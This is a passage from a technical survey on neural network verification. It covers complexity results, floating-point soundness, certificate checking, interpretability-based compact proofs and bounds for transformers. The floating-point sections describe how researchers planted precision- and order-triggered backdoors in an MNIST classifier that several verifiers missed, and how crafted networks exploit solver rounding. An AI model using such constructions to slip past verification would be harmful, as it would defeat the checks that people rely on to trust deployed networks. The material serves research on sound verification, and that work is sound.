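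The proof is correct, but it needs extremely long numbers. The problem can stay short because its bit-width is written as a number, and a width of about a million bits takes only 21 binary digits to write. Alsmann and colleagues distinguish this case from the usual one, in which the network is already quantized and its weights are written out in full.

| | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
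|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bit-width stated separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit-width stated separately, floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

To explain the first row, suppose the weights are written out in k bits. An input in k-bit numbers is then about as short as the problem itself, so it can serve as a certificate. Checking the certificate means running the network on it and checking the specification, which is quick for both kinds of specification. When the problem only states the bit width, the certificate may be exponentially longer than the problem, and the argument fails for bit-vector specifications.

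Alsmann and colleagues describe a widespread misunderstanding, namely that quantization itself raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE, and attribute the increase to the richer specification language instead. Their own table shows that this is only half of the explanation, because the same language leaves the problem NP-complete when the network is already quantized. The increase requires both a bit-vector specification and a separately stated bit-width. (For floating-point numbers, they recover the upper bound of PSPACE if the exponent has a fixed length.)

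The networks in the experiments above typically meet neither condition, since they use 4 to 10 bits and mostly have to satisfy robustness specifications. The PSPACE result therefore does not explain why verifiers for quantized networks are still so far behind. But the two problems can both be NP-complete and still differ in difficulty in practice. The linear relaxations that the fastest verifiers rely on fail on the staircases, and far fewer people have worked on tools for quantized networks.

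## From the mathematical network to the running program

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which also rounds, though much more finely than an 8-bit format. Apart from the tools for quantized networks, the verifiers described so far analyse the network as a function on real numbers. A "holds" answer from a sound method can still be false for the deployed network, because the verifier may round its own bounds in the wrong direction, the deployed network may compute something other than the real-valued function, or the verifier's code may have a bug.

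### Rounding inside the verifier

Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so they include every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next one they include is 2²⁴ + 2. Suppose a verifier that works in single precision needs an upper bound on x + 2²⁴ for x in [0, 1]. The true maximum is 2²⁴ + 1, but ordinary rounding turns this into 2²⁴, which is too low to be a sound bound.

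The usual remedy, used by DeepZ and DeepPoly, is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Here that gives the sound bound 2²⁴ + 2. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), many other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum, assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

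Verifiers that call an integer-programming solver also depend on that solver's rounding. Zombori and colleagues exploited this in 2021 with a network built to cause numerical errors in the solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack on a range of verifiers, it worked only on ones that use numerical optimization.

### A network that changes with its environment

Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's output can still lie outside them because it depends on the precision and order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ computed from left to right is 0, because the first addition rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision the result is 1, because 53 binary digits are enough to represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

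An attacker can use this to hide a backdoor. Let d be a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from constant inputs, and let the network output |x| + 2(1 − d) for x in [−1, 1]. In real arithmetic d is 1, so the network computes |x|, as in the running example, and a verifier can correctly prove that its output never exceeds 1. In single precision d is 0, and the output lies between 2 and 3. A verifier that calculates with exact fractions would not detect the backdoor, because it would only analyse the real-valued network more accurately.

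Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can still be unsound if it uses the deployed network's own precision and rounds outwards. Consider the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in single precision. From left to right every step is exact, so interval arithmetic returns [2, 2]. If the hardware starts with 2²⁴ instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. The interval is sound for the real-valued sum but misses the 0 that the deployed network can produce. They show that such cases exist for every standard floating-point format and rounding mode if the additions may happen in any order. DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes have the same problem, because on a sum of constants they reduce to a form of interval arithmetic.

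Bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the network always does its additions in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier would need to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Obvious candidates, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

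The order varies in practice because software libraries and GPUs split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this by putting backdoors into an MNIST classifier. When PyTorch ran one of the resulting networks on a GPU, the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it processed the same images one at a time.

They then tested DeepZ, DeepPoly, two verifiers that refine these with integer programming, MIPVerify, MN-BaB, and two verifiers from the CROWN family. None of them detected a backdoor triggered by a change of precision, which cut accuracy to 0.11% when it activated. Szász and colleagues also built three backdoors triggered by the order of additions. Every verifier detected the easiest, whose malicious output already falls within the bounds computed in the default order. DeepZ, DeepPoly and their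 refinements also detected the second, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. No verifier detected the best hidden one. It did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, so it shows a gap in the guarantee but not a working attack.

### How much rounding matters without an attacker

False guarantees can also arise in networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the allowed image closest to being misclassified, and randomly changed its pixels by up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors produced a different label. Each implementation of the network needed its own attack because each rounds differently. They also obtained false guarantees from CROWN, but only by choosing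 the network's weights or architecture themselves.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray investigated whether ordinary test images are affected too, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions and whose code is formally verified. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the margin can change, and certifies an image at radius ε if its margin exceeds Lε. The computed L is usually larger than necessary, and this slack might absorb any rounding errors.

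A certificate proved for the mathematical network doesn't always hold for the running program. Murray found false certificates for all three single-precision image classifiers tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the radii the classifiers were designed for, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certificate. Lower precision makes the problem worse, and in half precision, which has 11 binary digits, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

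Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes very little. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But large floating-point numbers have fewer digits left to represent small differences, and for 24 of the certified images the search found an image within the radius that the deployed network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier led to 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. For single-precision networks, rounding seems to be a serious risk mainly when the weights come from someone who may want to deceive the verifier.

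### Proofs that allow for rounding

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the difficulty because it adds integers, and the order of integer additions doesn't matter unless something overflows. Szász and colleagues mention it as a route to soundness for deployed networks, citing work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) that bounds the rounding error. The exact verifiers for quantized networks also benefit from fixed-point arithmetic, although they have only handled small networks. If a network has only a few inputs and they are rounded to a grid, its developers can also run the deployed program on every grid point.

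Murray's own method certifies floating-point networks by subtracting a bound on the rounding error from the margin. An image x is certified at radius ε if, for every other class,

(margin computed at x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the difference between the deployed and real-valued margins at x, and E₂ does the same for every other image within the radius. Both are necessary because L applies only to the real-valued network. The argument uses E₁ to get from the deployed network to the real-valued one at x, L to get from x to another image x′, and E₂ to get back to the deployed network at x′.

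The error bounds come from a standard result about sums of n products. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the error of the whole sum is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for 784 inputs the first factor is about 0.00005. The bound holds for every order of additions. It also grows with the size of the weights, which exposes the backdoor described above. The neuron d adds three products whose absolute values total about 2²⁵, so the permitted error is about 6, and the analysis must allow for d being 0.

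The table shows the share of test images that Murray's program certified for single-precision networks. For the last column, the program also ran each network in double precision to measure the actual rounding error at the image and the size of the neurons' values, which tightens the bounds.

| Classifier | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
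| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The loss is largest on CIFAR-10, where the input values are large compared with the permitted change, so the rounding errors are large compared with Lε. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray found. It certified nothing in half precision. It has only been tested on fully connected ReLU networks and does not yet cover the special-purpose operations of many hardware accelerators.

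DeepPoly can also account for rounding in the deployed network, but it adds an error term for every product in its analysis, and these terms build up. With rounding included, the share of images that DeepPoly certified and the CIFAR-10 classifier labeled correctly fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray deliberately undercounted DeepPoly's rounding errors. The same share for Murray's method fell from 35.95% to 27.52%.

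Mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding by representing the result of each operation as an interval. The tool FMIPVerify does this, but Murray notes that its evaluation used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table.

The most direct approach is to verify the network's source code. A C program specifies the order of its operations, but ONNX, the file format used in the verification competition, does not. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this approach can reveal. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic, but in single precision, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

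Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems as C programs and gave them to eight general-purpose software verifiers, with a limit of 15 minutes each. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The tools did best on single layers, solving 42% on average. On 331 problems taken from the neural network competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none, although these networks had at most 512 neurons. Source-code verification checks the program rather than the mathematical network, but so far it works only for very small networks.

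### How often verifiers are wrong

Even a verifier that handles rounding correctly can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the tools that gave incorrect results in the 2026 competition, or answered "violated" without supplying a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect result or missing counterexample | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
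| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, are not on the list. Agate is an early prototype, so its total is weak evidence about the field. The figures are also not rates of false proofs, because the table counts missing counterexamples together with false "holds" results, which are much more dangerous. It also leaves out any false "holds" result that no other tool contradicted.

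Rounding makes it harder even to decide which answers are wrong. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that met the specification's constraints to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a specification while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the output. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample counts, and the organizers can use it to penalize a tool that answered "holds". If the output violates the specification only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

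The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic. An input very close to the boundary can therefore violate the specification in ONNX Runtime but not in the real-valued network that most verifiers analyse. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the new rule as a compromise.

To find false proofs, the organizers need questions whose answers they know but the tools cannot easily find. The encoded 3SAT formulas meet this need but look nothing like trained classifiers. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, uses small feed-forward and residual networks built from common operations. Some of its specifications have planted counterexamples that are hard for the usual gradient-based attacks to find. A verifier that returns "holds" on one of these is unsound, even if no competing tool finds the violation.

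### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can instead supply a certificate with each "holds", so that users only have to trust the program that checks it. Suppose the verifier has proved that the output of the running example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], never exceeds 1.2. The certificate could look like this:

- Split on the sign of x.
- If x ≥ 0, the output is x. An output above 1.2 would require x − 1.2 > 0. Adding the known inequality 1 − x ≥ 0 gives −0.2 > 0, which is false.
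- If x ≤ 0, the output is −x. An output above 1.2 would require −x − 1.2 > 0. Adding x + 1 ≥ 0 again gives −0.2 > 0.

The checker adds up the inequalities and confirms that the cases cover all inputs. It doesn't have to search, so it can be short, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

Marabou can produce proofs in the form of such a tree of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* describes two drawbacks. The verifier must record every case, which can take a lot of memory, and it must turn off any optimization that the proof format does not support, which makes it slower. Even in a better format, some true specifications would have no short proof unless NP and coNP are equal.

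The same work proposes merging neurons first to shrink the proof. The certificate then has two parts, one showing that the small network satisfies the specification and one showing that the small network covers every behaviour of the original. For merging with interval biases, the second part only has to confirm that each interval contains the values of the neurons it replaces. The search can use any fast verifier. A slower, proof-producing verifier repeats the work on the small network only after the fast one returns "holds". The approach should save memory if the small network needs far fewer cases, but the proposal does not yet include measurements.

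Another possibility is to prove the verifier's own code correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. It calculates with exact fractions, so during setup it took tens of hours to bound the first layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Murray's version does most of this work in double precision, adds a proven bound on the rounding error, and takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network. But neither program gives a full guarantee for the deployed network. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has verified code but assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, which is why it issued the false certificates described above. Murray's theory covers the deployed network, and the proof checker Rocq has confirmed it, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

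Murray developed the theory and the code with the help of generative AI. Rocq checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it, so for the theory Murray only had to review the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. The Python code has no comparable safeguard. Murray audited it and confirmed on three models that its calculations without rounding match the verified certifier's.

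Work on checked proofs is further along for binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is 1 or −1. Each neuron only tests whether at least a certain number of conditions hold, so there is no rounding, and the deployed network can match the mathematical one exactly. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver for such networks that records its proof steps, and a checker whose correctness they proved down to the machine code. In a test on 125 robustness specifications that hold, the solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit.

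Checking took longer than solving. Solving alone averaged 16 seconds, and solving and checking together averaged 60 seconds, with the one unconfirmed proof counted as 1,000 seconds. Other methods produced proofs that were harder to check. RoundingSat, a solver that works with a more general kind of constraint, proved 123 of the specifications, but its checker confirmed only 67 within the time limit.

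The checker also exposed a bug in the new solver. When the solver reversed the signs in a neuron's condition, it failed to update its record of which values it was watching, so it drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues say this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. They note that, as of 2025, no fully verified proof checker existed for the tools that verify ordinary networks.

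## Interpretability explanations as abstractions

The abstractions described so far come from general rules that don't account for what a particular network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by studying which parts of a trained network compute what, using its weights and internal values. Their explanations are coarse abstractions because they describe a few parts of the network and leave out the rest. Such an explanation gives a guarantee only if someone also bounds the effect of everything it leaves out.

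### From an explanation to a bound

Suppose training has produced the network

g(x) = 1.02·ReLU(x) + 0.97·ReLU(−x) + 0.01·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

A natural explanation is that g computes |x|, using one neuron for each sign, and that the third neuron is unimportant. This is not quite true, so by itself it proves nothing about g. But we can write down what it leaves out:

0.02·ReLU(x) − 0.03·ReLU(−x) + 0.01·ReLU(x − 0.5).

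Interval arithmetic shows that this residue lies between −0.03 and 0.025. Since |x| is at most 1, g never exceeds 1.025. Interval arithmetic applied directly to g gives a looser bound of 1.995, because it doesn't account for the first two neurons never being on together. The explanation includes that fact, so interval arithmetic only has to bound the small residue.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

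In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. They trained 151 models for K = 4, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each model has one attention head and no ReLU layer. The head scores each number, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the numbers' contributions to the output. The last number also contributes to the output directly.

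Their explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 60, 12, 31, nearly all the weight falls on 60. For 60, 59, 59, 59, only about 53% does, so sequences with close numbers are harder to get right. The order of the numbers and the direct contribution hardly matter.

Gross and colleagues aim to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A proof consists of a general argument that some calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for the specific model. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. Running the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof.

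A much shorter proof only checks sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. These are enough because comparing a wrong answer with the right one comes down to a sum with one term for each position. The wrong answer wins if a certain weighted average is positive, and multiplying that average by the total of the unnormalized weights turns it into the sum without changing its sign. If we fix the largest and last numbers and ignore order, the sum is highest when all the remaining positions hold the same number, the one with the largest term. The proof deals with order by assuming the worst case.

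A proof that checks only pairs of numbers is shorter still. It treats all numbers well below the largest alike and assumes the most harmful contribution any of them could make. It counts the model's answer as wrong for any sequence in which another number is too close to the largest without equalling it. For the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this excludes about 7% of sequences.

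The shortest proofs also use the explanation of the attention scores. A table of the scores has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. In the table's strongest pattern, the score rises with the column's number and is nearly the same in every row. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. These proofs calculate it exactly and only bound the rest.

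| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The first step cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next cuts it by only a further factor of 16 and loses 25 points. Simplifying the attention scores does not reduce the work at this model size, although it would make the operation count grow more slowly as models get larger.

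Some of the loss arises for the same reason that interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on x + (−x). When two parts of the model depend on the same number, minimizing each part separately can use a different value of that number for each. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before minimizing. Without this step, the proof that checks pairs guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

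The tightness of the bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs that simplify the attention scores in the same way, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose scores were closer to the single pattern. The trend was clearest for one type of proof, where this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The proofs are most useful when there are too many sequences to run. For K = 20, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof based on three numbers finished in under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Sampling suggests the true accuracy is about 99.5%.

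These results cover every possible input, while most robustness proofs cover only the inputs near a given one. But they guarantee only that the model is right on at least a certain share of inputs, not that it never fails. They also assume the model's arithmetic is exact, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding to future work.

### Structureless errors

Most of the accuracy lost in the shortest proof comes from small remainders with no visible pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. If 10,000 such errors are each 0.01 in size and have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that uses only their size must allow for a sum of 100.

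In the number-finding models, the attention scores are the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, multiplied the remainders, and asked how much their product could change the difference between two scores in the same row. For comparison, raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

| How the remainder is bounded | Largest possible effect |
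|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some, then bound row by row | 7.9 |
| Combine the largest stretch factor of each matrix | 43 |
| Bound row by row, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Combine the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

The true effect is about a quarter of a one-number step, which is harmless. A bound of 97 corresponds to about 14 steps, so a proof that uses it only works for sequences whose largest number is far larger than the others. A bound of 2,732 corresponds to about 390 steps, which is more than the numbers' entire range of 63, so it proves nothing. The remainders mostly cancel, but confirming this requires the multiplication that the short proof is meant to avoid.

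An ordinary interpretability experiment would not reveal this problem. Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, or replacing its values with zeros or averages. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it must replace the unexplained parts with the most harmful values they could take.

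Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, better interpretability will not be enough, because there is no overlooked mechanism to find. They suggest, as one alternative, replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

Deeper networks make the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build, in principle, a compact proof from a crosscoder, a second model trained to describe the values inside a network as combinations of learned features. In such a proof, each layer can multiply the error it receives and adds a new one, as in the error bound of Chau and colleagues for reduced networks.

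The new error arises because the proof treats each feature separately, although several can act on the same neuron. For example, if one feature contributes 1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the ReLU outputs 0, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. The size of this discrepancy measures how far the features are from being independent parts of an explanation.

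### Other small models

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to judge between competing explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier research teams had studied such networks and proposed different algorithms to explain how they work.

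One part of these networks is the running example again. Each rearrangement has a sign, s, which is 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign of the combination of x and y is s(x)s(y). The network adds the following amount, up to scaling, to the score of each candidate answer z:

s(z)·(1 − |s(x) − s(y)|).

It uses two ReLUs to compute the absolute value. If x and y have the same sign, the absolute value is 0 and the even candidates gain. If the signs differ, it is 2 and the odd candidates gain. This is correct in both cases, but it only narrows the answer to half of the candidates.

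The main finding of Wu and colleagues is that the parts of the network that do the rest of the computation approximate a function with a strong symmetry, in which a candidate's score depends only on how it relates to the right answer. The proof constructs an idealized network that has this symmetry exactly and bounds its margin. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones, and counts an input as correct if the margin is large enough that this difference cannot change the answer. The same argument carries a margin over from a network to its quantized version.

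The program that computes the bound takes the explanation as an input, but it must never return a bound above the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation can therefore waste effort or give a useless bound, but it cannot produce a false guarantee.

With the new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. They could not obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. The speedup is modest, and the bound was below 95% for more than half of the networks, but the method worked well for comparing explanations.

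Modular addition became a standard test case after Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained how a small transformer adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that their account doesn't explain how the network's ReLU layer computes what the algorithm requires. It shows that the neurons together perform numerical integration, approximating an integral by a sum. Wu and colleagues note that this makes it possible to bound the model's error in linear time.

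### Testing an explanation by intervention

Most interpretability research tests explanations by experiment. Causal abstraction formalizes these experiments. It treats the explanation as a simple causal model and maps each of that model's variables to a part of the network. The researcher then changes a variable in the simple model, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still match.

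For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the explanation could be that the first neuron holds the positive part of x, the second holds the negative part, and the output is their sum. We can test this by running the network on x = 0.6 and recording the first neuron's value, 0.6. We then run it on x = −0.3, where the neurons' values are 0 and 0.3, but replace the first value with the recorded 0.6. If the explanation is right, the output should be 0.9, and it is. No ordinary input activates both neurons, so this tests the network's internal workings in a way that comparing outputs on ordinary inputs cannot.

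Such a test shows that the part has the predicted effect on the inputs tried. If the inputs are random draws from some distribution, many successful tests also show that failures are rare on that distribution. But the tests guarantee nothing about other inputs. For example, the earlier network agrees with |x| at 201 test points but has a narrow spike between 0.50 and 0.51. The three neurons that create the spike cancel one another out at every test point. Replacing the values of the two neurons that compute |x| at one test point with their values at another therefore always gives the predicted output, but the network is wrong by 2 at x = 0.505.

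An explanation can also pass a test without being complete. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) states axioms that a good explanation should satisfy and confirms that the 2023 account of modular addition satisfies them. It also notes that the account doesn't fully capture the model's behaviour when the intermediate values are rounded in simple ways.

False positives are a more serious concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the field's methods to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Several interpretability methods, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates and testing them against explicit alternatives. A sound lower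 bound on accuracy guards against this problem because it can never exceed the random network's poor accuracy.

Researchers can also prove that a mechanism persists beyond the input where they found it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this by bounding the attention inside a pretrained transformer over a neighbourhood of an input. The resulting certificates distinguish between published findings that look equally good on single inputs. They prove that a particular mechanism keeps operating on nearby inputs, which is narrower than a guarantee about the model's output.

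### Explanations of a single prediction

Another kind of explanation identifies input features that are enough to determine a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their original values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. This kind of explanation is the result of a proof, whereas a compact proof uses an explanation to reach its result.

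Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by

1.5 − a − 0.8b − 0.6c,

where the features a, b and c are all 0 in the original input and can each rise to 1. If only one of them varies, the lead is always at least 0.5. If b and c both vary, it is at least 0.1, so fixing a is sufficient. If a varies together with either of the others, the lead can become negative. This means that fixing b and c is also sufficient and minimal, although it takes two features instead of one.

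The usual algorithm begins with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt requires answering a verification question, so an image with 784 pixels needs 784 of them. The resulting explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. In the example, trying a first gives {b, c}, and trying b first gives {a}.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* makes each question easier by asking it about a network with merged neurons, whose output ranges always contain the original scores. In the paper's example, a network scores its two classes 15 and 46 on the input (0, 1, 1). If the last two features stay at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, the original scores stay within [15, 22] and [46, 55], so the last two features are sufficient. Suppose merging widens these ranges to [10, 30] and [40, 60]. The second class still scores higher, and since the original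 scores lie inside the wider ranges, it scores higher in the original network too.

If the wider ranges overlap, the method refines the merged network and tries again. As the network grows, the explanation can only shrink, and it ends up minimal for the original network. Every intermediate explanation is sufficient, so a user can stop at any time. Much of the final explanation emerges while the network is a small fraction of its full size. In the paper's comparison, explanations from heuristic methods were usually not sufficient.

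FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, keeps the full network and uses linear bounds to free many features at once. Freeing every feature that passes an individual test would be unsound, because a, b and c in the example each pass alone but cannot safely be freed together. FAME instead bounds how far each wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's. The bound is a starting value plus a contribution from each feature that varies. If the total is at most 0 for every wrong class, all those features can safely be freed together.

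In the example, the starting value is −1.5, and features a, b and c contribute 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The largest set that keeps the total at or below 0 is {b, c}, which leaves a as the explanation. Finding the largest set is a packing problem with one limit for each wrong class. Its solution does not depend on the order in which a program considers the features.

The linear bounds are loosest when all features may vary, and if the starting value is above 0, FAME cannot free any features. It therefore repeats the calculation with a limit on how many features may vary at once, then tests the remaining features individually. An optional final stage searches in parallel for features that can alter the prediction when changed alone, since every sufficient explanation must contain them. An exact verifier can then remove any unnecessary features from the explanation. The number removed measures how much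 larger the coarse bounds had made the explanation than it needed to be. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a residual network on CIFAR-10, where exact methods become impractical.

These explanations are closely related to robustness proofs. If a prediction is robust to every allowed change, the empty set is sufficient because no pixels need to be fixed. Otherwise, the explanation identifies pixels that make the prediction robust once they are fixed. It does not show how the network uses those pixels, and it applies only to one input and the chosen range of changes.

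### The prospects for complete explanations

A compact proof of a large model's behaviour would need an account of everything in the model that could affect that behaviour, and current explanations are far from complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an analysis can find a real mechanism without finding the others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most methods for tracing a model's computations explain only the choice of a single token, while many behaviours of interest span a long response.

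Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this has proven difficult, and it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

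Besides difficulty, Lindsey gives another reason, which is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need ways to monitor internal activity. They also need to investigate why models have misbehaved. A partial explanation can help with both. A monitor that detects most instances of a problem is useful even if nobody can bound what it misses, but a proof with the same gap is not valid.

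Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds widely, better explanations should be possible, with smaller remainders to bound. But the attention head in the number-finding models was already well understood and had small remainders, and the proofs still lost most of their strength when they had to bound those remainders without multiplying them out.

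## Sound bounds for large language models

The number-finding transformers in the compact-proof experiments have one attention head each, while a large language model has dozens of layers with many heads in each. Nobody appears to have computed useful sound bounds for a whole large language model over a set of different prompts. Researchers have made more progress by fixing the prompt and bounding the probability that the response fails a test. This works for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but each result covers only one prompt.

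### Products, softmax and normalization

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. As in the number-finding models, the head uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average the values.

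A verifier for a ReLU network multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights, but for attention it must also multiply uncertain quantities by each other. Suppose each layer computes x(2 − x) and the first layer's input lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The true output of that layer lies in [0.99, 1], but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives [0.81, 1.21]. After a second layer, the true range is [0.9999, 1] and the computed interval is about [0.64, 1.44]. The computed interval doubles in width with every layer, although the true range shrinks.

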